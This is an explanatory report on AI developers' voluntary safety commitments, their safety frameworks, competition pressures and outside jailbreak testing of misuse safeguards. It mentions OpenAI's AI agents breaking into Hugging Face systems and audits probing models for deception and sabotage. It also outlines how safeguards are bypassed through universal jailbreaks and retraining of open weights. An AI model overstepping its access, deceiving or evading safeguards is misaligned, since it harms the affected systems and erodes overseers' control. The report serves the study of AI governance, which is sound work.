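# Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers and the evidence on whether they work

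## What AI developers have promised and how the promises are meant to work

Voluntary safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about how they will test, protect and release their models. No law requires the companies to make these promises or, in most cases, to keep them. The promises mainly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023 the large developers have promised to look for dangerous abilities before release, to block uses such as getting help with biological weapons, to publish what they find and, in some cases, to stop work if protections are not ready. The companies wrote most of these promises themselves and, for the most part, judge whether they have kept them.

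Many developers signed a joint text agreed with the US government in 2023, another agreed with the British and South Korean governments in 2024, or both. The 2024 text also required each company to write its own safety framework, and these frameworks now contain the details of what companies have promised. California and the European Union have since passed laws covering some of the same subjects, and a further White House accord followed in September 2026.

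### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first joint promise in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight pledges:

1. Red-team new models, that is, have staff and outside experts act as attackers, looking for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers.
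2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Invest in security against hackers and insiders who might steal unreleased model weights, the internal parameters that make up a trained model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or similar means by which people can recognise AI-generated sound and images.
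6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The pledges vary considerably in how firmly they bind the companies. The companies agreed to give significant attention to five areas in red-teaming, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself. They agreed to "invest" in security, without specifying an amount, and to "work toward" information sharing. The sixth pledge is easier to check, since one can see whether a report on a new model exists, although companies may leave out test results they think it irresponsible to disclose. No pledge has a penalty for breaking it or an outside body to verify it.

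The scope is narrower than the list suggests. Where a pledge mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", for which the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as reference points. Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank CNAS (2023), pointed out at the time that the commitments therefore did not apply to new systems no more capable than GPT-4. "Current" is also ambiguous. If it means the frontier of July 2023, these pledges cover almost every large model of recent years, but if it means the frontier on the day a model is released, they never cover the models of a company that stays slightly behind the leader.

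In September 2023 eight more companies joined, bringing the number to 15. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has the same eight pledges but applies them to a different set of models, those more powerful than the best one the signatory itself has produced. This rule is stricter for a company well behind the leaders, because its next top model is covered even if other companies already have better ones. The September wording is looser elsewhere. Companies need to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they commit to red-teaming only in ways consistent with their contracts as well as the law.

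The companies intend both versions of the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The Biden administration presented them in July as a first step towards binding obligations. Neither version specifies who decides whether a new law covers enough of the same issues to end that version.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

A company could keep every White House pledge and still release a model that it had found, and reported, to be dangerous. The second joint promise was meant to address this. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They were the seven original White House signatories and Cohere, IBM, xAI, Mistral AI (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung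 Electronics (South Korea), and Zhipu.ai (China).

Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, how the company had chosen them, and what it would do if a model reached one. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The definition of frontier AI is broader than the one in the July 2023 text because it includes models that only match the most advanced ones.

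The companies kept wide discretion. Each one sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may change its approach later if it publicly explains the change and its reasons. It may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging its risks and its adherence to the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

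Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and it proposed such frameworks in 2023. Its undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Researchers have also begun to grade the frameworks' contents, as in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

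### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, says how it will test for it, and commits to certain protections if a model turns out to have it. This way, nobody has to decide now how dangerous models will be in three years. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the same process, in which developers set thresholds, attach specific protections to each, and are prepared to pause if the protections are not in place.

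A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stronger protection. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes predefined thresholds as something all safety frameworks have. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own revision.

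OpenAI's handling of a model called GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 shows the whole sequence from test to release. The company's rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The framework applies only to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at Critical could create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it. In cybersecurity, a model would reach Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without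 human help.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the following test results as the grounds for placing Astra at Critical, the first model the company had put at that level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Because material from that benchmark might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

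In biology, the step from score to level is easier to follow because OpenAI compares the model with human experts. A model reaches the High threshold there if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the release, describes four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The results of three are below.

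| Test | Expert mark used as threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

Astra passes the mark on the last of these only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct, on the cautious assumption that a model that declines a question might have known the answer. Including the fourth test, Astra passed the mark on three out of four, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution. OpenAI also noted that two of the tests may have become too easy to distinguish between models. Under its framework, the company weighs all the available evidence, so the scores alone don't settle the decision.

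OpenAI began its protections in cybersecurity before the finding was firm. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It tightened the isolation of its test environments, strengthened the encryption of the model's weights, began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the Astra results and to an incident in which its AI agents had broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity being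 monitored.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and what counts as a pass. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI is also supposed to halt further development of a model rated Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and continued other work under stricter controls. Whether this met the requirement depends on how one interprets "further development" and "specified".

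### Who writes, tests, decides and amends

The company writes the framework. OpenAI consults outside experts, industry bodies and the US government where it considers this appropriate, but none of them has to approve the text.

The company also runs most of the tests. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested some aspects of Astra before release but noted that limited time restricted the depth of its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside.

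OpenAI also decides internally whether to release a model. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, receives the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management may accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's advice, but outsiders see only what the company publishes.

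Finally, the company may itself amend the framework that is meant to restrain it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and version 3.4 in 2026. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in 2026. There can be good reasons to revise a framework, since testing methods improve and a threshold written before anyone had seen the relevant ability may turn out to be too high or too low.

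A developer can also loosen its commitments without amending its framework. Under the competitor clause in OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge for itself that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI (2026) maintains a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for the practices that California and EU rules now cover.

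### The layers of safeguard, and what happens when weights are public

A safeguard here is a technical measure meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm. Developers of commercial models use several at once because they expect each to fail sometimes.

Developers first train the model to recognise harmful requests and decline them. People get round this with jailbreaks, which are inputs or methods that lead the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, for example by disguising the request as something innocent. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Those prompts were built to be difficult, so the figures don't indicate how the models perform in ordinary use, but they show why a developer would not rely on refusals alone.

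Classifiers are separate models that screen requests to the main model, or its answers, and block those they flag as harmful. Some analyze the text, while others, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, analyze the main model's internal activity as it runs. If a user tricks the main model into complying with a harmful request, a classifier may still block the exchange because the same trick may not work on it.

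Account monitoring works more slowly and covers a longer stretch of behaviour. A single question about a piece of network software may be harmless, but fifty in a week form a pattern. Staff and automated systems look for such patterns after the event and shut down the accounts behind them. OpenAI says it aims to catch malicious users before they have done harm on an unacceptable scale, which implies that some will get answers first. With Astra, OpenAI also made the model more cautious towards accounts the company had assessed as higher risk.

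The last measure is to restrict who can use the ability. OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Restricting access helps because finding a flaw to repair it looks much the same as finding it to attack, and the other layers handle that problem badly. Like the classifiers, restriction also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned users that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work.

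A model with strong cyber abilities might also do damage by taking unauthorised actions, even without a malicious user, and developers have added protections against this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use the model, and defences against both misuse and misbehaviour after public release.

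Nearly all of this depends on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can run it without the developer's classifier. The developer also cannot monitor or close their accounts, or limit access to people it trusts. Refusal training is retained in the weights, but anyone who has them can train the model further until it stops refusing. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by stating that testers should try such retraining when the company plans to release the weights. Developers also cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so a jailbreak that a company could patch on its own service within days will keep working on those copies indefinitely.

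Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. According to METR, safeguards at deployment work only as long as the developer keeps the weights securely in its possession. This is why the White House commitments include a pledge on computer security, and why eleven of the twelve frameworks have a section on protecting weights.

### Five ways a promise can fail

Five things can go wrong after a company signs a safety commitment. The company may never run the test, publish the report or add the protection it promised. It may interpret the promise so narrowly that the wording does not cover the model or situation at hand. It may rewrite the promise to allow conduct that the old version ruled out. It may do everything it promised, but the measure may not work because attackers get past the safeguard or the test misses the danger. Or it may not release the evidence outsiders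 need to tell whether it kept the promise.

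## The argument from competition: why self-imposed limits may give way

Any of these failures could happen through carelessness, but critics of voluntary commitments expect them because AI companies compete, and a company that restrains itself may lose business to one that does not.

The argument is that a serious safety promise will sometimes oblige a company to release a model late, turn away paying customers, or spend computing power on monitoring instead of training. Rivals then gain some of the business it gives up, because customers who want the best model now can buy it elsewhere. The company cannot easily absorb the loss, since it depends on investors and cloud providers for the billions it needs to train its next model. No outsider can make the company keep its promise or stop it from rewriting the terms. If all of this is true, companies will keep their promises when they lose little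 by doing so and drop them when they would lose a lot. Safety frameworks are especially vulnerable because they require the most from a company when a new model is very capable, which is also when the model is worth the most.

Protections clearly cost developers money, as OpenAI's estimate of 20% extra computing for monitoring suggests. It is much less certain how many customers a company would lose during a delay of a few weeks, or whether investors would punish it for the delay.

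### A two-company example

Suppose two companies each decide whether to hold back a new model until its protections are ready or release it sooner. The table gives the value of each outcome in arbitrary units.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A does not need to know what B will do, because racing is better for A either way. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same reasoning applies to B, so both companies race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A plain promise to hold back does not change this, because each company still gains by breaking it.

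This result depends on racing alone being worth 4 to the racer. If racing alone made a serious accident so likely that its value fell to 2, a company would do better to hold back when its rival holds back, though it would still do better to race when its rival races. Each company would then mainly need reassurance that the other would hold back, and a believable public promise could provide it.

Repetition also changes the result. AI companies release models every few months, so they face this choice many times. Suppose each company holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a company puts on the next round relative to the present one. Holding back in every round is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). Racing now earns 4 once and 1 in each later round, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good whenever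 *d* is 1/3 or more, so even fairly impatient companies could keep holding back.

The companies would need more patience if racing were harder to detect or more rewarding. If a company can race for two rounds before its rival notices, *d* has to be at least 0.58. If racing alone is worth 21 instead of 4, perhaps because the first company to reach some level of AI expects a lasting lead, *d* has to be at least 0.9. A company that expects the next release to settle the contest has no later rounds to lose, so repetition gives it no reason to hold back.

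A company can also make its promise conditional on its rival's conduct. If A commits to hold back if B does and to race if B races, B can no longer race alone. B gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it holds back. For this to work, B has to believe A, and each has to see what the other is doing. A still has a reason to cheat once B has held back.

The competitor clauses in safety frameworks are a rough version of such a promise. They let a company follow a less careful rival and so avoid the outcome worth 0. But the company itself judges what its rival is doing, and with a dozen developers, one careless company could give all the others an excuse to follow it. Akash Wasil, an early critic of the frameworks, objected that they could not handle a race without government intervention. Wasil still thought Anthropic was right to admit that it might have to break its policy if a reckless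 rival were about to cause a catastrophe. Steven Adler, who once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, proposed in April 2025 a minimum testing period for frontier models, so that careful testing would not put a company behind its rivals.

### When keeping a promise pays

Even without a rival that answers in kind, a company may keep a promise because it fears the consequences of being caught. If it looks only at money, it will keep the promise as long as

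cost of keeping it < chance of detection × loss if detected.

If a promise delays a release by 30 days and each day of delay costs $50 million, keeping the promise costs $1.5 billion. The daily figure is an assumption, but a realistic one. Gallagher (2026), in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts Anthropic's revenue at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught breaking the promise, keeping it is worthwhile only if being caught would cost more than $3 billion.

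The required loss changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Length of delay | Cost at $50 million a day | Loss needed at 10% detection | Loss needed at 50% | Loss needed at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $250 million | $2.5 billion | $500 million | $250 million |
| 30 days | $1.5 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 90 days | $4.5 billion | $45 billion | $9 billion | $4.5 billion |

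The daily cost of a delay could well be lower than $50 million, since customers would keep paying for existing models, or higher if some of them left for good. If a developer were caught, most of its loss would have to come from how customers, staff and investors reacted, because California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

Some broken promises are easier to detect than others. Outsiders can easily see that a company has failed to publish a report, but they can rarely see that it cut a test short. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post from 2024, complained that people paid almost no attention to what the frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. More people check now, but they depend heavily on what the companies disclose. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported hacking incidents involving their models in July 2026, an opinion piece in Fortune (2026)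 pointed out that no independent institution would have discovered them if the companies had kept quiet.

Vague wording weakens a promise even when outsiders can see everything the company does, because they also have to agree that what they saw is a breach. If outsiders notice half of all breaches, and the company can explain away half of those as a matter of interpretation, the chance of being caught falls to 25%, and the company would have to face a loss of $6 billion for the 30-day promise to hold.

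A company can avoid the risk of being caught breaking a promise by openly changing it. This probably damages its reputation less than a discovered breach would, because the company has not deceived anyone and can give its reasons. A company under pressure would probably choose an open change whenever that would hurt it less than keeping the promise or risking a secret breach.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted much the same in July 2024. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, they argued that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and providers of computing power need a return on enormous sums, and can take their money and machines to another developer if a company's principles threaten that return. Even a company founded for safety must then behave much like one that maximises profit. On this view, a framework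 lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to. Hermle and Leicht also feared that the frameworks would do harm by persuading politicians that companies were already dealing with the problem.

They supported the prediction with the case of Meta, which had no framework at the time and didn't seem to face political scrutiny or lose business as a result. That example is weaker now because Meta later published a framework. Anthropic is a better example, since Holden Karnofsky and Jared Kaplan cited competitive pressure there when explaining why the company dropped its pause commitment in 2026. Still, "easily" is too strong as a general claim. Companies have kept many parts of their frameworks, including some that cost them money, and the prediction is more plausible for promises that would stop a valuable model for months.

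### Writing, applying and grading one's own rules

A company has reasons to judge itself leniently even without competitors. A developer with the whole market would still earn more by releasing a model than by withholding it, and it would still set the threshold, run the test and decide whether the model had passed. Gallagher reports Adler's objection that companies should not be allowed to grade their own homework, and adds that they also write the grading standards.

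Competitive pressure can weaken a company's self-imposed limits even when nobody is dishonest. Test results often leave room for judgement, as the biology scores of OpenAI's Astra did, and people who have worked towards a release for months have a motive to prefer the reading that lets it go ahead. OpenAI chose the cautious reading in that case, but outsiders cannot tell how often companies do so because they rarely see the internal debates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group and make its thresholds externally enforceable.

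In some other industries, companies do much of the work themselves but cannot both choose the rules and certify that they have met them. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* gives the example of drug companies, which conduct their own clinical trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. In financial reporting, as Gallagher notes, a separate nonprofit writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees it.

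Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded the institute AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) published alongside the launch, proposes giving auditors secure access to non-public information and having them examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance, with greater confidence in the findings at higher levels. Under such audits, companies would no longer be the only judges of their own compliance. Audits would do little about weak rules, however, since a company could deliberately write an easy standard and then pass an honest audit against it.

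OpenAI has partly addressed the objection with its pilot of embedded assessments. The pilot has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes, but it does not change who writes the framework.

### Chemicals after Bhopal and nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The chemical industry tried something similar after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. In 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and reported it to the association. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for doing badly.

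King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports on toxic emissions that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly.

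The members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, and they warned that members might simply have reported their emissions more accurately. But they found no sign that membership helped. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the members' record would have looked impressive without a comparison with non-members.

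Companies that join such a programme may differ from others in ways that affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Stricter rules at a plant in New Jersey, for instance, might lead a company to join without directly changing pollution at its plant in Louisiana. In the 2013 version, which covered 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants owned by non-members. The programme did not require outside certification in those years.

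American nuclear operators did much better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over one hundred interviews to compare the industry before and after. Rees found that safety standards, operations and management had changed dramatically, and credited INPO with much of the change. This evidence differs in kind from the evidence on chemicals. Interviews can reveal how inspectors changed the way a plant worked, but INPO was active at every US plant, so there were no non-members to compare, and its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed after the accident.

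INPO also had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that fewer companies were involved, that government regulation limited competition among them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish those that did not cooperate. INPO twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Devanney, a blogger highly critical of the commission, thinks insurance mattered more. Under the US law on nuclear liability, plant owners in effect insured one another, and a plant outside INPO could hardly have got insurance. Each owner therefore had a financial interest in the others' safety, and INPO sent experienced plant operators who knew where to look for trouble.

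A nuclear operator had little to gain by racing its competitors and much to lose from someone else's accident. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, all of which would suffer if one of them caused a disaster. It is closer to the chemical industry in how hard the companies compete and how much they assess themselves. Researchers also lack any AI equivalent of the emissions reports that made King and Lenox's study possible.

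### The case for voluntary rules

Defenders of voluntary commitments think critics underestimate what a company loses by abandoning one. Staff who joined because of a safety promise may leave, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. Business customers may doubt the company's other assurances. If the company used the promise to attract investors or sell its products, it may face claims that it misled them. The Decoder describes how business customers and insurers could pressure developers to accept outside audits, even if no law requires them. Companies also set up teams and routines to carry out their promises, and these are harder to remove than the written promise itself.

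Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competitive pressure to release models has given companies strong reasons to make them behave better. Rinehart cites results from Petri, an automated auditor that uses long, realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other misconduct from a model. A second model then scores what the model did. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI improved markedly on these tests during 2025 while also becoming more capable. Rinehart says xAI is an exception and accepts that the trend may not continue.

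This is good evidence about faults that customers notice. A model that deceives its user or ruins a piece of work is a bad product, and the company that fixes it first gains business. A model that helps one person in ten million make a pathogen may be an excellent product for everyone else, so customers give the company much less reason to fix it. Adler (2025) also argues, in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, that competition can improve safety at some companies without ensuring that all of them are safe enough. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, around the joint deadline it had agreed to in Seoul, so the deadline may have influenced Meta more than competition did.

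Another argument for voluntary rules is that companies can correct them as they learn. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document", and Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presents its policy as a way to turn broad concerns into practical guidelines and learn from the attempt. A company would also have good reason to write only weak rules if it could never loosen them.

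The policy writer Dean Ball takes this further in discussing California's law, which requires developers to publish frameworks but lets them decide most of the content. According to Gallagher, Ball sees this flexibility as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and technologists are better placed to lead. Two of the biology tests for Astra, for example, may already be too easy, and a law that named them could have kept companies running them for years. A detailed standard might also prevent a company from adopting something better. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) also want to avoid overregulation in the short term, but they want the government to use that time to build its capacity to regulate competently later. Gallagher concedes that policymakers should probably not write technical standards and proposes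 that independent expert bodies do so under government oversight. That would answer much of Ball's objection if those bodies could revise their standards quickly enough.

Many defenders of voluntary rules see them as a step towards law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, compares them with early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations and regulators later built on them. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) calls the company's responsible scaling policy a prototype for regulation, and says that enforceable rules are also needed because society will want assurance that companies are keeping their promises. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of such policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that they already reduced risk by making protective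 work urgent and a pause more likely, but that they could not replace regulation. This defence accepts much of the argument from competition, since it requires voluntary rules only to last until binding ones are ready and to be good enough for regulators to copy.

### What would tell the two sides apart

The most direct evidence would be how a company acts when keeping a promise hurts its business. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 counts against the view that companies will never slow down for safety, but it lasted only weeks, and OpenAI decided when to end it. Defenders of voluntary commitments would have a much stronger case if a company accepted a delay of several months while a close rival released a comparable model.

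Calls for restraint are less informative, because each company in the two-company example would also rather see both hold back than both race, and would gain if only the other listened. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). It would be more informative if one of them slowed down without waiting for the rest.

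The written record of changes to companies' safety frameworks can help show whether competition is driving them. If companies are revising their frameworks because they have learned something, the changes should include tighter rules as well as looser ones, and the companies should be able to point to new evidence. If competition is responsible, the changes should mostly loosen the most burdensome rules, and should come when a company's own model is nearing a threshold or a rival has just moved ahead.

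The defenders' claims about reputation can also be tested by measuring staff departures, lost contracts and increases in insurance premiums after a well-publicised breach. If these losses came to a few million dollars, concern for reputation would not be enough to make a company keep a promise that cost it a billion.

Secret breaches are the hardest to study, because the known cases are mostly those that companies chose to reveal. Outside assessors with real access could compare a company's internal records with what it had published. If they were free to publish their findings and found few unreported failures, that would be good evidence that companies keep their commitments even when outsiders aren't checking.

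## Tests of misuse safeguards: how hard they are to bypass

Outsiders can test a developer's claim that it blocks help with biological weapons or cyberattacks without seeing the company's internal records. They can pose as attackers and see how long the safeguards hold. Although the results don't show whether the company followed its own procedures, they show whether the safeguards work, which matters at least as much.

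Government testers have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have examined, but the effort required ranges from minutes to many hours, depending on the company, the type of harm and whether the weights are public. Because the effort varies so much, the results don't prove some critics' claim that promises to block misuse are worth little.

### Timing an expert attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much of this testing. Its staff pose as attackers, usually in cooperation with the developer, and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets one model to comply with a range of harmful requests. They record how much expert time the search takes. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the jailbreaks its staff found reliably drew out forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

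AISI looks for universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many steps. Someone trying to grow a pathogen, for example, would need many answers, so getting one by luck would be of little use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks, where a model working as an agent may need dozens to hundreds of turns. Finding a new jailbreak for every turn takes far more effort than finding one universal jailbreak, and it also makes the model do the work less well.

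Measuring how long it takes to find a jailbreak is more informative than recording whether one was found, since every system would get the same result on the second measure. But Xander Davies, whose team at AISI carries out these attacks, called the time a "pretty rough metric" (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). The time depends on how skilled the attackers are, what they already know and how much of the system the company lets them see. Timing also stops at the first success, so it doesn't show how many other jailbreaks remain.

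Attackers also get better with practice. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress over the previous two years, the team had developed more sophisticated attacks. A safeguard that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take the same people less time now, so results from different years are not directly comparable.

### What AISI found by the end of 2025

AISI's best-known result compares two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer biological misuse requests and more than seven hours for the second. They used an already public weakness on the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second. Part of the fortyfold difference therefore reflects the time needed to develop an attack, and the first model's developer could have closed some of the gap by fixing a known weakness. AISI expected that a novice would need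 far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second one.

The other comparisons in the table come from Davies, who gave rounded figures.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
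| Recent models from two companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The second comparison shows that a model can be well defended against one danger and poorly defended against others. Companies often build extra classifiers only for biology. Biological misuse may also be easier to prevent, because developers can block more requests without annoying honest customers when those requests have few legitimate uses. Even for biology, coverage was patchy, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

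Safety frameworks may partly explain this pattern. Biological weapons are among the dangers they identify most clearly, and a company that has promised strong protection at a biological threshold has a reason to spend money on it. AISI's data can't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that biological misuse is easier to block. Either way, a company's claim to have "robust safeguards" means little unless it specifies the type of harm.

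Open-weight models did much worse than closed ones, since users can remove most of their protections. They are 15 times easier to break, according to a summary of Davies's talk. AISI warned that closed models may also become harder to protect when companies let customers retrain them or use them without some of the usual safeguards.

More capable models were only slightly better at resisting attack in data that AISI analysed from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people tried to make models misbehave. AISI compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The trend was slightly positive, as Davies noted, but far too weak to explain a fortyfold difference. AISI attributed the strength of safeguards mainly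 to the effort and resources that companies had put into them.

Companies' promises to build safeguards matter because safeguards don't improve automatically with each new model. A company has to choose to spend money on them, and the argument from competition suggests that some will choose to spend less. AISI's sample may make the industry's safeguards look stronger than they are, because its most thorough tests of closed models depend on companies volunteering, and a company with weak safeguards has less reason to volunteer.

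### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra

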